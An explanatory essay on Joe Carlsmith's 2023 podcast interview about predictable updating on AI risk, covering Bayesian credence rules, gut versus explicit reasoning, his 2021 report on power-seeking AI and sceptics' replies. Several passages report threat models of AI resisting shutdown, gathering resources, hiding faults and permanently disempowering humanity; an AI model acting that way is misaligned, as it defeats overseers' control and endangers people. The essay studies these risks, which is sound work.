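# Joe Carlsmith on how we change our minds about AI risk: the 2023 Future of Life Institute interview

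## The interview and the probability rule behind it

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher with a doctorate from Oxford. In 2023 he studied existential risks from artificial intelligence at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. On 22 June 2023 he appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in an episode titled *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, an interview of about two hours and 24 minutes with the host, Gus Docker. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had all come out in the previous seven months, and the Bing chatbot had made news by threatening some of its users.

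The interview draws on *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 8 May 2023), which describes a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. When a new AI model comes out, people try it and find it better than the last one, and many who had not worried about AI become worried. That makes sense if the progress surprised them. If they had expected it, they learned little, and it is unclear why their worry should change much.

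A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. A misaligned AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. Carlsmith uses "AI risk" narrowly, to mean existential catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. He also calls this outcome "doom". Predictable updating is when a person changes their credence in a direction they could have foreseen.

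### The expected-credence rule

The argument rests on a rule from Bayesian probability theory, which treats credences as probabilities and describes how they should change with evidence. The rule is that one's current credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences one might have at some later time, each weighted by the chance of ending up with it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "conservation of expected evidence" in a short post of the same name (Yudkowsky, 2007). A plainer label is the "expected-credence rule".

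The derivation takes a few lines. Let H be the claim (doom, say) and E some evidence that one may or may not see. H can come true along with E or without it, and these two cases exclude each other, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

Write P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. By definition, P(H and E) is P(E) × P(H | E), and the same goes for not-E. Substituting gives the law of total probability:

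P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E).

This equation relates credences held at a single moment. It becomes a rule about belief over time if we also assume that a person who learns E adopts the credence they had already assigned to H on the supposition of E. The right-hand side is then the weighted average of the two credences they might have later, and the left-hand side is the credence they have now. More possible observations add more terms.

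Yudkowsky's example of a violation comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described the logic of witch trials in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to hide their wickedness. But P(H) is the average of P(H | E) and P(H | not-E), so they cannot both be higher than P(H). This means a wicked life has to be evidence against witchcraft if a good life is evidence for it.

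The rule allows people to predict which way they will probably update, though it is often wrongly shortened to "you can't predict which way you'll update". Suppose someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99% sure that their credence will rise to 100%. They can't adopt that rise in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that their credence will fall to 0%, and the average of the two outcomes, 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0%, is the 99% they already hold. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, puts this misreading first on a list of errors and notes that the shortened version holds exactly only in symmetric cases, where one starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

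The mistake is common even among people who ought to know better. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes a Facebook post in which Yudkowsky praised living "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect", and Carlsmith complains that such remarks leave out the crucial words "in expectation". People who notice their credence creeping upward are also told to "just update all the way", a slogan that the LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* traces to the same rule. Someone who has become 95% confident that a candidate will win, as the candidate keeps rising in the polls, would be foolish to jump to 100% just to avoid a foreseeable change later.

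Lewis gives a milder case that is closer to ordinary forecasting. In January 2022 a forecaster thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of re-election as French president. The next piece of news will probably favour Macron and raise the figure to 63%. Bad news would be more surprising and would lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad. A forecaster in this position will often make several small updates in the same direction without doing anything wrong.

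So a steady drift towards worry does not convict anyone by itself. What matters is how far the credence moves and how likely the person thought the move was. The essay's main example is GPT-6, which in 2023 was a name for a model some way off. Someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. They put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their credence in doom today should be

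0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

They can predict with 80% confidence that they will become more worried. The 80% chance of an 8-point rise and the 20% chance of a 32-point fall cancel out, because each contributes 6.4 points to the expected change.

Now take a person who also thinks GPT-6 is 80% likely to be scary smart, but who puts the probability of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't. That gives 18% overall. GPT-6 then turns out to be scary smart, and their probability of doom jumps to 50%. Carlsmith shows the inconsistency with a bet, setting aside the trouble of collecting on it. Before the release, this person would agree to sell a ticket for $30 on the condition that GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The ticket pays $100 in the event of doom, so they expect to value it at $20 if that condition is met. Once it is met, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

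### How far a credence can rise

The rule also caps the chance of a large increase. A credence should have at most a 1/x chance of ever growing x-fold. For example, it should have at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold.

The word "ever" needs some care. Applied to a fixed date, the rule constrains only the credence one will have on that date, and a credence could grow tenfold in the meantime and fall back. The way round this is to imagine a person who stops looking at evidence at the moment their credence first reaches x times its starting value p. If that never happens, they carry on to the end. The expected-credence rule holds at every step along the way, so it holds for the credence at which they stop, and the average of that final credence is still p. Let q be the chance that they stop early. In those cases the credence is at least xp. In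 all the others it is at least 0, since no credence can be negative. Therefore

p ≥ q × xp, and so q ≤ 1/x.

A jump to certainty is the extreme case. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin mention in passing that a Bayesian who starts at 5% has at most a 5% chance of reaching 100%.

For someone who puts the probability of doom at 1%, the bound allows at most a 50% chance of ever being at 2% and at most a 10% chance of ever being at 10%. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Carlsmith also gives the example of someone at one in a million, who should see at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching one in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, that person's chance of ever reaching 1% is at most one in 10,000. The bound is stricter than it looks when the probabilities are small. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% adds only 0.09 percentage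 points and hardly feels like a change of mind, but it is a tenfold increase, and the person should have been at least 90% sure it would never happen.

The same bound applies to pessimists. Someone 99% sure of doom gives survival a 1% chance, so they should see at most a 10% chance that their estimate of survival will ever reach 10%, and at most a 2% chance that it will ever reach 50%. Carlsmith asks people who are 99.99% sure of doom whether they really think they are so unlikely to become more hopeful.

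There is a companion to this bound that is easier to use in conversation. Go back to the law of total probability and drop the second term, which cannot be negative:

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H | E).

A person's credence in a claim must be at least the probability that they will see some piece of evidence multiplied by the credence they would have after seeing it. This sets a minimum even when they don't expect to see the evidence. In the interview, Carlsmith imagines a future GPT-7 that can solve Millennium Prize problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. This was far beyond any AI in 2023. Suppose a sceptic gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance and admits that seeing it would raise their credence in doom to 1%. Their credence today must then be at least 1 in 100,000, so an estimate of 1 in a million would be too low by at least a factor of ten.

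The floor only tests whether a sceptic's probabilities are consistent. A sceptic who fails the test can raise their current estimate, but can also decide that the event is less likely, or would be weaker evidence, than they said. There is no mathematical reason to prefer the first option.

### When a non-worrier should expect to worry more

Evidence usually points towards the truth, so people should generally expect to become more confident in what they already think likely. Carlsmith describes a scientist who does not believe in God. God could appear before her in a tower of flames at any moment, and each moment that this doesn't happen should make her very slightly more confident that he doesn't exist. She can predict that she will die a firmer atheist than she is today. Similarly, a person who thinks doom unlikely should normally expect to grow calmer, because they should expect that progress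 will stall, that researchers will learn to understand what goes on inside AI systems, or that signs of deception will not turn up. If they privately expect to get more worried instead, something is wrong with their reasoning.

There are exceptions, though, including some quite reasonable views about AI. The clearest one comes from the researcher Katja Grace, who discussed the essay with Carlsmith at length. In her example, you are in a boat on a river, and you are 80% confident that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. If there is, there is a 10% chance that it is big and will kill you, and a 90% chance that it is small and you will survive. Your credence in dying is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. After a mile there will probably be no sign, and your credence will rise to 10%. So you are 80% confident that you will become more worried about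 something that you think, and will go on thinking, probably won't happen.

The waterfall example also applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Someone may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of killing everyone, and that little evidence about the size of the risk will be available beforehand. This person should become more worried as the years pass and progress does not stall, then less worried once AGI has arrived and things have gone well. Grace's other example is a long drive planned for three o'clock, with a 10% chance of falling through. The probability of a car accident that day rises gradually as three o'clock approaches, then falls as fewer miles remain.

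But the rise has to be modest. Under the 1/x bound, an increase that you are 80% sure of can be at most a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the waterfall example's rise from 8% to 10% is the largest possible at that probability. Any increase that you consider more likely than not has to be less than a doubling. If you pass the place where the sign should have been and now think you have a 50% chance of dying, the missing sign cannot be the whole reason. Either you have noticed something surprising about the size of the waterfall, or you never really held the 10%.

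The example also depends on not being able to hear the waterfall from upstream. If a big waterfall sounds different from a small one, a person who expects a small one should expect to be reassured on the way. Carlsmith leaves open how much evidence about AI will be available in advance, but he told Docker that it would be surprising if none leaked out ahead of time.

### Where the model fits people badly

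The derivation assumed that people reach their later credences by learning something and reasoning properly from it. Philosophers have argued about this for decades in connection with Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which tells people to treat their future selves as experts. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, finds the principle intuitively plausible but open to many apparent counterexamples. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' cases resemble that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would derange him. Ulysses should not adopt today whatever he expects to believe while he is tied to the mast. Similarly, a person who expects to be frightened by some future machine has to decide whether the fear will come from learning something or from distorted thinking. The formula cannot settle that question, which Carlsmith calls a judgement call.

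Carlsmith is also wary of people using the rule against each other. In an invented dialogue, someone demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person resists, then says one in 10^50, then corrects it to one in 10^40. The questioner objects that the number has just risen ten-billion-fold, which a good Bayesian should have thought almost impossible. Carlsmith sides with the person answering, who had never worked out what to expect of their own future credences and was just naming a number. He thinks AI doom is a much better subject for rough numbers than potato presidents are. But the example still raises a problem for his own argument, because the 1/x bound is most severe for tiny credences, which are the ones people are most likely to have made up on the spot. I would give the bound more weight against a considered 1% than against a casual one in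 a million.

The dialogue also shows a change of mind that comes from thinking, without new evidence. Real people often change their minds this way, although a textbook Bayesian never would, having already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Carlsmith sees no reason for someone to hold back a better answer about the potato just because it makes their earlier self look incoherent. Lewis is more willing to stretch the rule, and treats an afternoon of careful thought much like an opinion poll, which should improve a forecast in ways one can partly anticipate. The rule still has some force on that view, because a person who suspects that an hour with the arguments would double their credence has a good reason to spend the hour.

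Carlsmith's view also shifts with his mood. On some days he cannot see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for doom strikes him as oddly specific. The rule allows swings as long as the expected future credence equals the current one. Grace suggested that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so that different parts lead to different estimates. But the rule limits how often regular swings can happen, as a commenter under the essay on LessWrong showed for a person whose credence in doom moves back and forth between 20% and 30%. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3. Each fall has a probability of at most 7/8, because it takes the credence in survival from 70% to 80%. Ten rounds of this have a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, which is under half a percent. A Bayesian would therefore not expect to alternate between two such views several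 times a week for the next year.

Augenblick and Rabin generalize this by calculating how much a Bayesian's credence should move on average. They measure movement by squaring each change in the credence and adding up the squares. For a Bayesian who eventually learns the truth, the expected total is p × (1 − p), where p is the starting credence. From 20%, that is 0.16, which equals eight round trips between 20% and 30%. It also equals 1,600 one-point changes, or about thirty years of weekly ones. This fits Thomas Kwa's claim, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, that one-point changes in most weeks can be perfectly rational. When Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Carlsmith is concerned with a different error, which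 is changing one's mind too late.

Carlsmith advises against shading a new estimate down to keep it consistent with an old one. A sceptic who once gave doom a minute probability might, after some alarming demonstrations, feel closer to 20%. The 1/x bound makes such a large rise look absurd, but the more likely explanation is that the old figure was far too low. It is worth checking whether the sceptic once knew something they have since forgotten. If not, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving to the better number. He more than doubled his own published estimate soon after 2021. He suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty stop people from making such changes far more often than respect for their old calculations does.

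## Gut feelings and abstract models

Embarrassment may explain why people are slow to correct a low estimate, but not why the estimate started so low. Carlsmith thinks it started low because people judge distant and unfamiliar events with only part of their minds. He calls explicit reasoning the "head" and visceral expectation the "gut". People can have a correct model of what is coming in their heads and still expect life as usual in their guts. In the interview, he describes this as the difference between believing something and realizing it.

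### Believing and realizing

Some recruits go to war wrongly expecting glory. Others correctly predict that the trenches will be horrible and that some of their friends will probably die. But they make this prediction among flags, clean uniforms and smiling relatives, and the trenches still shock them.

A patient whose scan shows terminal cancer is in a similar position. They always knew they would die, and the cause and date may be close to what they would have guessed. Yet people who get this news often start treating their relationships as more precious and other concerns as trivial. Carlsmith thinks the advice in Tim McGraw's country song about this, "Live Like You Were Dying", is good Bayesianism, because if you know what the scan would teach you, you can learn it now.

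His third case is two 1980s films about nuclear war and its aftermath, the British *Threads* and the American *The Day After*. Their first audiences had lived with the Cold War for decades and knew roughly what the bombs would do, but the films still shook them. Carlsmith was shaken too when he watched the films much later, although little in them surprised him.

Katja Grace illustrates the general point with the Second World War, which was abstract to people in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet, but was no less terrible for that. So a lack of visceral worry is weak evidence that a danger is unreal. But these are anecdotes, and the danger was real in all of them. A well-made film could frighten people just as badly about something that will never happen, so the anecdotes don't show that vivid judgements are more accurate than detached ones.

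### Why Carlsmith stopped trusting his gut

Carlsmith used to take the opposite view. He first heard about AI risk in 2013, at a picnic in England, where he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. A few years later he found the arguments hard to answer but still couldn't picture what they described. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked in 2017 and 2018, he asked someone passing through the kitchen how to imagine an AI killing everybody, and the person said "whirling knives".

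He thought this sense of unreality might be informative. People often use arguments to show which group they belong to, whereas gut reactions evolved to deal with tigers and falling boulders. If an idea convinces you intellectually but you have no gut reaction to it, you may be agreeing only to fit in with your group.

Seeing his abstract models come true changed Carlsmith's mind. Some years before the interview, he and a colleague had built a simple model of when advanced AI would arrive, including a "wake-up" when the world would notice what was happening and take it seriously. The model felt crude and slightly unreal. Then ChatGPT came out, and Carlsmith thought the public reaction was more or less what they had meant, though a bigger wake-up might still be ahead. People worried about AI had also long predicted that companies would race each other, and in early 2023 the head of Microsoft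 announced that a race had begun.

Carlsmith kept being surprised, at a gut level, by things he had expected. He had predicted that language models would improve quickly, but he still felt a jolt when he tried the newest ones. In April 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, where they invited each other to a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw a picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. Yet when a friend had told him months earlier that AI agents would soon be living in simulations, he had simply nodded.

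Trevor Levin, another acquaintance, suggested the phrase "noticing your non-confusion" for catching oneself doing this. Noticing confusion means realizing that something has happened that one's beliefs did not allow for, whereas a person who notices non-confusion realizes that their beliefs did allow for it and that it surprised them only at a gut level. A small change of mind may still be right, since their considered beliefs were uncertain too, but a large one suggests that their gut feelings had not reflected information they already had.

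The wake-up supports Carlsmith's models of AI progress and of how the public would respond to it. It is much weaker evidence about whether misaligned AI will end in catastrophe, which nobody has yet been able to observe. Docker raised a version of this problem when he asked why an impressive chatbot should make anyone think AI is more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that the fear was always about systems too capable for people to stop, so greater capability is worrying unless understanding and control improve along with it.

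Abstract reasoning has also sometimes gone too far. Carlsmith mentions intellectuals after the Second World War who were sure that the world was about to end, and stories of people who did not bother with their pensions. A gut feeling that ordinary life would continue was the more accurate forecast. He acknowledges that some people worried about AI may be making the same mistake.

### What a distant guess can cost

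Gut feelings also explain the jump in the earlier example, where someone promises to sell a $100 doom ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. The seller's 20% estimate of doom was a guess about a distant model, made without any gut feeling. When the model arrives, gut feeling also affects the estimate, which rises to 50%.

The $30 sale is a bad deal by the seller's new estimate, but they don't necessarily lose money on it, since they keep the $30 if doom never comes. A trader who knew the jump was coming could make the loss certain. If GPT-6 is scary smart, the seller will value the ticket at $50 once it is out, so they should be willing to buy it back at that price, which loses them $20 whether or not doom comes. If GPT-6 isn't scary smart, they avoid this loss because the original sale is cancelled. So the trader offers a side bet in advance, in which the seller receives $4 if GPT-6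 is scary smart and pays $16 if it isn't. Someone who is 80% sure that it will be considers this fair, since 0.8 × $4 equals 0.2 × $16. With the side bet, the seller loses $16 in either case.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and Briggs gives the general method for constructing one. A Dutch book doesn't show whether the person should change their present estimate or their later reaction.

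### The 2021 report

Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a credence, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

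| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
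| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it highly unstable. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using optimistic or pessimistic numbers for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

Dividing Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate by the 65% he gave the first premise implies a risk of about 8% once the systems can be built, or a 92% chance of avoiding this danger. He tried to imagine standing in front of a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, in a world that might contain billions of them, and didn't expect to feel 92% safe. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. If the first premise stayed at 65%, that means a risk of more than 15% once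 the systems can be built.

Carlsmith had warned about this kind of error in the report, where he listed among the dangers of arguments with many premises that people find it hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier ones are true. By the fifth premise, readers are supposed to be picturing a world in which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. They can easily write down a conditional probability for that world without feeling much about it.

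However, the correction does not clearly show that Carlsmith's gut was right. The first premise only requires systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks. He imagined more powerful machines, and he partly concedes this when he tells Docker that the premise leaves their power ambiguous. Part of the gap between 8% and the fear he expected to feel may come from picturing a different machine. He also had other reasons for the change, including comments from the report's reviewers and more thought about how quickly AI might improve. He never finished the revision, but he added the note so that the 5% would not stand uncorrected.

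In the interview, Docker describes the two figures as a 5% and then a 10% risk of "extinction". The report estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which is broader. Its definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord and covers any event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. People might survive under AI systems that had permanently taken power from them, and that would almost certainly still meet the definition. The probability of literal extinction by this route is therefore at most Carlsmith's figure, and probably lower.

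By June 2023 Carlsmith was "comfortably above 10%". The 20% mentioned shortly afterwards in the interview is Docker's hypothetical. In November 2025, as he was leaving for a job at the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. That estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it does not measure quite the same thing, and both figures are too vague to show how far he has moved. He does say that he had become more pessimistic, which he attributes to spending much of the year working out the most promising plan he could find for making very powerful AI safe. In this case detailed thinking, rather than a new AI system, made him more worried.

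### Whether a future fear deserves trust

All of this assumes that the later, more frightened estimate is the better one. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self because he will have seen more by then. He also trusts people who are close to something to understand what it means. For example, he says a soldier knows what a casualty is, even though a journalist may have the accurate count. Fear of flying is the obvious counterexample. People with this phobia know they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they would be foolish to raise their estimate to match while still at home.

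van Fraassen's Reflection principle makes the assumption exact:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

One principle is that, supposing you will later have credence r in a claim A, you should have credence r in it now. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the expected-credence rule. Most philosophers find the principle implausible as it stands, according to the paper *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*.

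Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six types. In one, an imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, then under Reflection you should already be 99% confident that you can fly. In another, you are deciding whether to attend a university where you will probably come to believe in God, because all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. Enrolling there is not in itself evidence that God exists.

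The Dutch book does not justify the principle. A clever trader could also exploit someone who thinks they may take LSQ, and that person is still right not to believe they can fly. Briggs concludes that the bets reveal self-doubt, a suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be faulty, and that self-doubt is not a failure of logic. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) trace much of the continuing argument to cases in which people aren't certain of their own credences, and to whether they can still be relied on to act on those credences.

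Briggs offers a repaired version that is more useful here:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which you expect your later credence to exceed what your evidence will then support. Suppose a magician named Persi is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. Either way, he will leave you certain of what he says. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. Your later certainty will be 5 points too high, so your credence in heads now, supposing he convinces you of heads, should be 95%.

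The same calculation works for GPT-6. Someone might expect a scary-smart model to push them to 50% on doom. If they trust that reaction completely, D is zero and they should already be at 50% conditional on the model being scary smart. If they think 10 of the 50 points would be panic, they should be at 40%. If they also think there is an 80% chance of such a model, and a 10% chance of doom otherwise, their overall credence in doom today should be 34%. To stay at 20%, they have to believe that 30 of the 50 points would be panic. People with a fear of flying can defend a discount that large because they have been frightened on many flights that landed safely, and a sceptic about AI would need a comparable reason.

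Carlsmith told Docker that AI companies will have unprecedented power to manipulate human psychology, and that people will react differently to a charming, attractive avatar than to a clunky robot. Gut reactions could therefore be distorted, depending more on how a system is presented than on its capabilities or goals.

D can also be negative, because people get used to things. Carlsmith suspects that we imagine frightening AI in a strange, futuristic world, so when it arrives and we still have the same apartment, socks and bad back, we conclude it can't be what we feared. Docker says that ten years earlier he would have called a system that passed the bar exam artificial general intelligence, but by 2023 he was less impressed.

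Calming down can also be reasonable. People once treated chess as a peak of human intellect, then learned that it was a poorer test than they thought when a computer could win largely by brute-force search. Carlsmith wants the same rule to apply whether worry rises or falls. If he one day meets a very advanced AI and finds that it isn't so frightening, he thinks that should count as evidence that he is missing something now.

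### Keeping both

Carlsmith still did not want to ignore his gut. He has met people, many of them in the effective altruism community, who notice that gut reactions handle large numbers badly and decide to trust only explicit reasoning. He thinks they throw away information and make it harder for themselves to act, because a person will struggle to stay motivated to work every day on a danger that most of their mind does not believe in.

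Carlsmith's old rule was "crunch the numbers and then go with your gut". Unlike "shut up and multiply", a slogan for following the calculation, it meant looking at the figures and then deciding by intuition. He now gives the numbers more weight. If your gut feeling still conflicts with the calculation after you've seen the result, he thinks either may be wrong, and he has no formula for deciding between them.

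Carlsmith has some ways of bringing gut feelings and abstract models closer together. One is to write a concrete story about the future. Any detailed story is almost certain to be wrong, but writing one forces you to imagine things you might actually see. Another is to spend a day on a question that seems to need three months, and write down your best answer at the end. If a written forecast turns out wrong, you can learn from the mistake, while someone who goes only by feeling may drift between views without knowing what to correct.

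Making the danger vivid is bad advice for some people. They already feel it so strongly that it overwhelms them and makes it harder to act sensibly, and they may need more distance from their gut reactions. Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem, which he has not tried to solve. Dwelling on a fear doesn't always help, even when the fear is accurate, so someone who is right to put the chance of doom at 20% may still have no reason to picture it more clearly.

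## Why people become worried late

Many people who stayed calm about AI had reasons for it, as well as a sense that the danger wasn't real. Docker raised most of the usual reasons with Carlsmith, who had once accepted several of them.

### One more science-fiction story, or a second species

Most specific stories about the future turn out to be false, so anyone who tells one needs to supply evidence for it. Carlsmith accepts this, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he gives the "population bomb" as the cautionary example he remembers most. Some writers in the 1960s and 1970s predicted that population growth would soon cause mass starvation. Their argument was simpler than the one for AI risk and, at first sight, more convincing. The population was growing fast, and bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of food. The predictions were still badly wrong. In high school, Carlsmith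 also saw a documentary claiming that Earth would become like Venus unless people overthrew global capitalism almost immediately, and he is glad he didn't upend his life over it.

People who worry about AI tend to start instead by imagining that a second species, much more intelligent than humans, already lives on Earth, and asking why humans would still be in charge. From there, a good outcome is what seems to need evidence. Docker noticed that his credence jumped as he moved between these two starting points, and wondered if he was fundamentally confused. Carlsmith thought this was a normal part of reasoning about a hard question, since you have to combine several ways of looking at it and there is no formula for doing so.

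Part of the jump has a simpler cause, though. The second starting point assumes that very powerful AI will exist, which is one of the things people doubt when they begin from the first. The overall chance of doom is roughly the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance of doom if it does. Someone who puts these at 10% and 50% should put the overall chance at 5%, whichever starting point they use. Separating the two also helps in judging new evidence, because an impressive model is a good reason to raise the chance that very powerful AI arrives, but a much weaker reason to raise the chance of doom if it does.

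### Waiting for the experts

Nobody has time to check every alarming idea, so it is sensible to wait until experts take one seriously or a journal such as *Nature* publishes a paper on it. Carlsmith admits that part of him hoped the experts would look at the arguments and point out an obvious flaw. He criticises people who wait without asking how likely the experts are to become worried. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10% chance of such a paper in *Nature*, or something equivalent, within ten years, and says it would raise their credence in doom to 1%. Their credence now should then be at least 0.1%.

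Much of this evidence has since arrived. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems. It was a policy article, so a sceptic waiting for a laboratory demonstration could reasonably say that it didn't provide one.

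Experts still disagree about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The paper's survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study it.

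The same problem affects a February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, who had been invited because they worked on such dangers. They gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the question was not limited to misaligned AI. The mean was 34.1% and the median 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. On average, the group leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI and strongly towards spending more on the danger of people using AI to seize power.

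### A one in five million chance

David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report, put the probability of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Two other reviewers, working from the same premises, gave 3.5% and more than 77%. Thorstad's credence would have to grow 50,000-fold to reach 1%, so by the 1/x bound, the chance that it ever will is at most 1 in 50,000. If seeing a very impressive GPT-6 would raise his credence to 1%, he must have thought such a model almost impossible.

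Thorstad later called even this figure too generous. He also said he was not convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense, which is a more serious objection than disagreeing about the number. He explains a related worry in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). There are countless strong claims about the far future, and most of them exclude each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. For example, anyone can invent a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and Thorstad would put its probability below 10^-100. Someone who wants to give one of these claims a 1% probability needs to argue for that figure.

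He mainly argues against the claim that even a small chance of an enormous future should dominate our decisions. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, replied that his own 1% figure was only meant to illustrate how expected value works.

Thorstad is right to object to numbers that have no basis. But Carlsmith had argued for each of his six premises, and his consistency test uses whatever probabilities the sceptic supplies. Thorstad can avoid the test by refusing to supply any. He would still have to decide whether a given piece of evidence should worry him, but he could do that without a precise number.

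### Capable but harmless so far

A commenter on the newsletter AI Snake Oil makes a stronger version of Docker's point that a capable system need not be dangerous. The commenter argues that it is unrealistic for forecasters to imagine AI becoming more capable without becoming safer, because companies make their products more controllable as part of normal development. Carlsmith had allowed for such progress, but in June 2023 he didn't think people were seeing enough of it. Commercial pressure is also more likely to remove faults that customers notice than faults that a capable system could hide.

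Docker also asked what to conclude from repeated AI releases that caused no disaster. Carlsmith barely changes his view in response, because the worry was always about systems above some threshold of capability, and nobody serious had said that the existing models would destroy the world.

Scott Alexander works through a similar case in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories about Vladimir Putin. On one, each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike. On the other, the chance is zero. Three new weapons arrive and nothing happens. The first theory gave this a probability of 0.98³, or about 94%, and the second gave it 100%. Your credence in the first theory should therefore be

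0.94 / (0.94 + 1) = 48.5%.

After three quiet trials, confidence in the first theory has fallen by only 1.5 points. It would take 109 quiet trials to bring it down to 10%. If the theory had instead put the chance of a strike at 90% each time, three quiet trials would have cut confidence in it to about 0.1%. So the lack of a disaster is strong evidence against the view that GPT-4 would probably kill us, but hardly any evidence against the view that each new model has a small chance of doing so.

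Alexander thinks the danger from AI also rises with capability, as the danger from a drug rises with the dose. If so, early trials that cause no harm are even weaker evidence of safety. A sceptic can dispute this part of the argument, because even if any drug is toxic at some dose and AI will presumably become powerful at some point, it doesn't follow that powerful AI will turn against people.

### Agents with goals

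If the whole debate is mistaken, Carlsmith's best guess is that it relies too much on picturing AI systems as agents with goals. Such an agent resists being switched off and gathers resources because both help with almost any goal. Older versions of this picture added that the agent has a utility function, which scores every outcome, and tries to maximize that score. Future AI may not fit this description well. If AI systems remained tools, they could still do harm, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it misalignment.

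Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the danger imaginary. A candidate for president really is trying to win, and a machine could pursue a goal in the same sense. Programmers can also easily turn a system that isn't an agent into one. GPT-4 wasn't an agent in the worrying sense, but they could build one from it by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next. Carlsmith hopes people can get useful work, including safety research, from systems that lack the dangerous kind of agency.

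Thorstad presses the objection further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He grants that power is useful for many goals, but argues that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many things, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone who argues from the usefulness of power to catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems will care so little about people that they would permanently disempower humanity.

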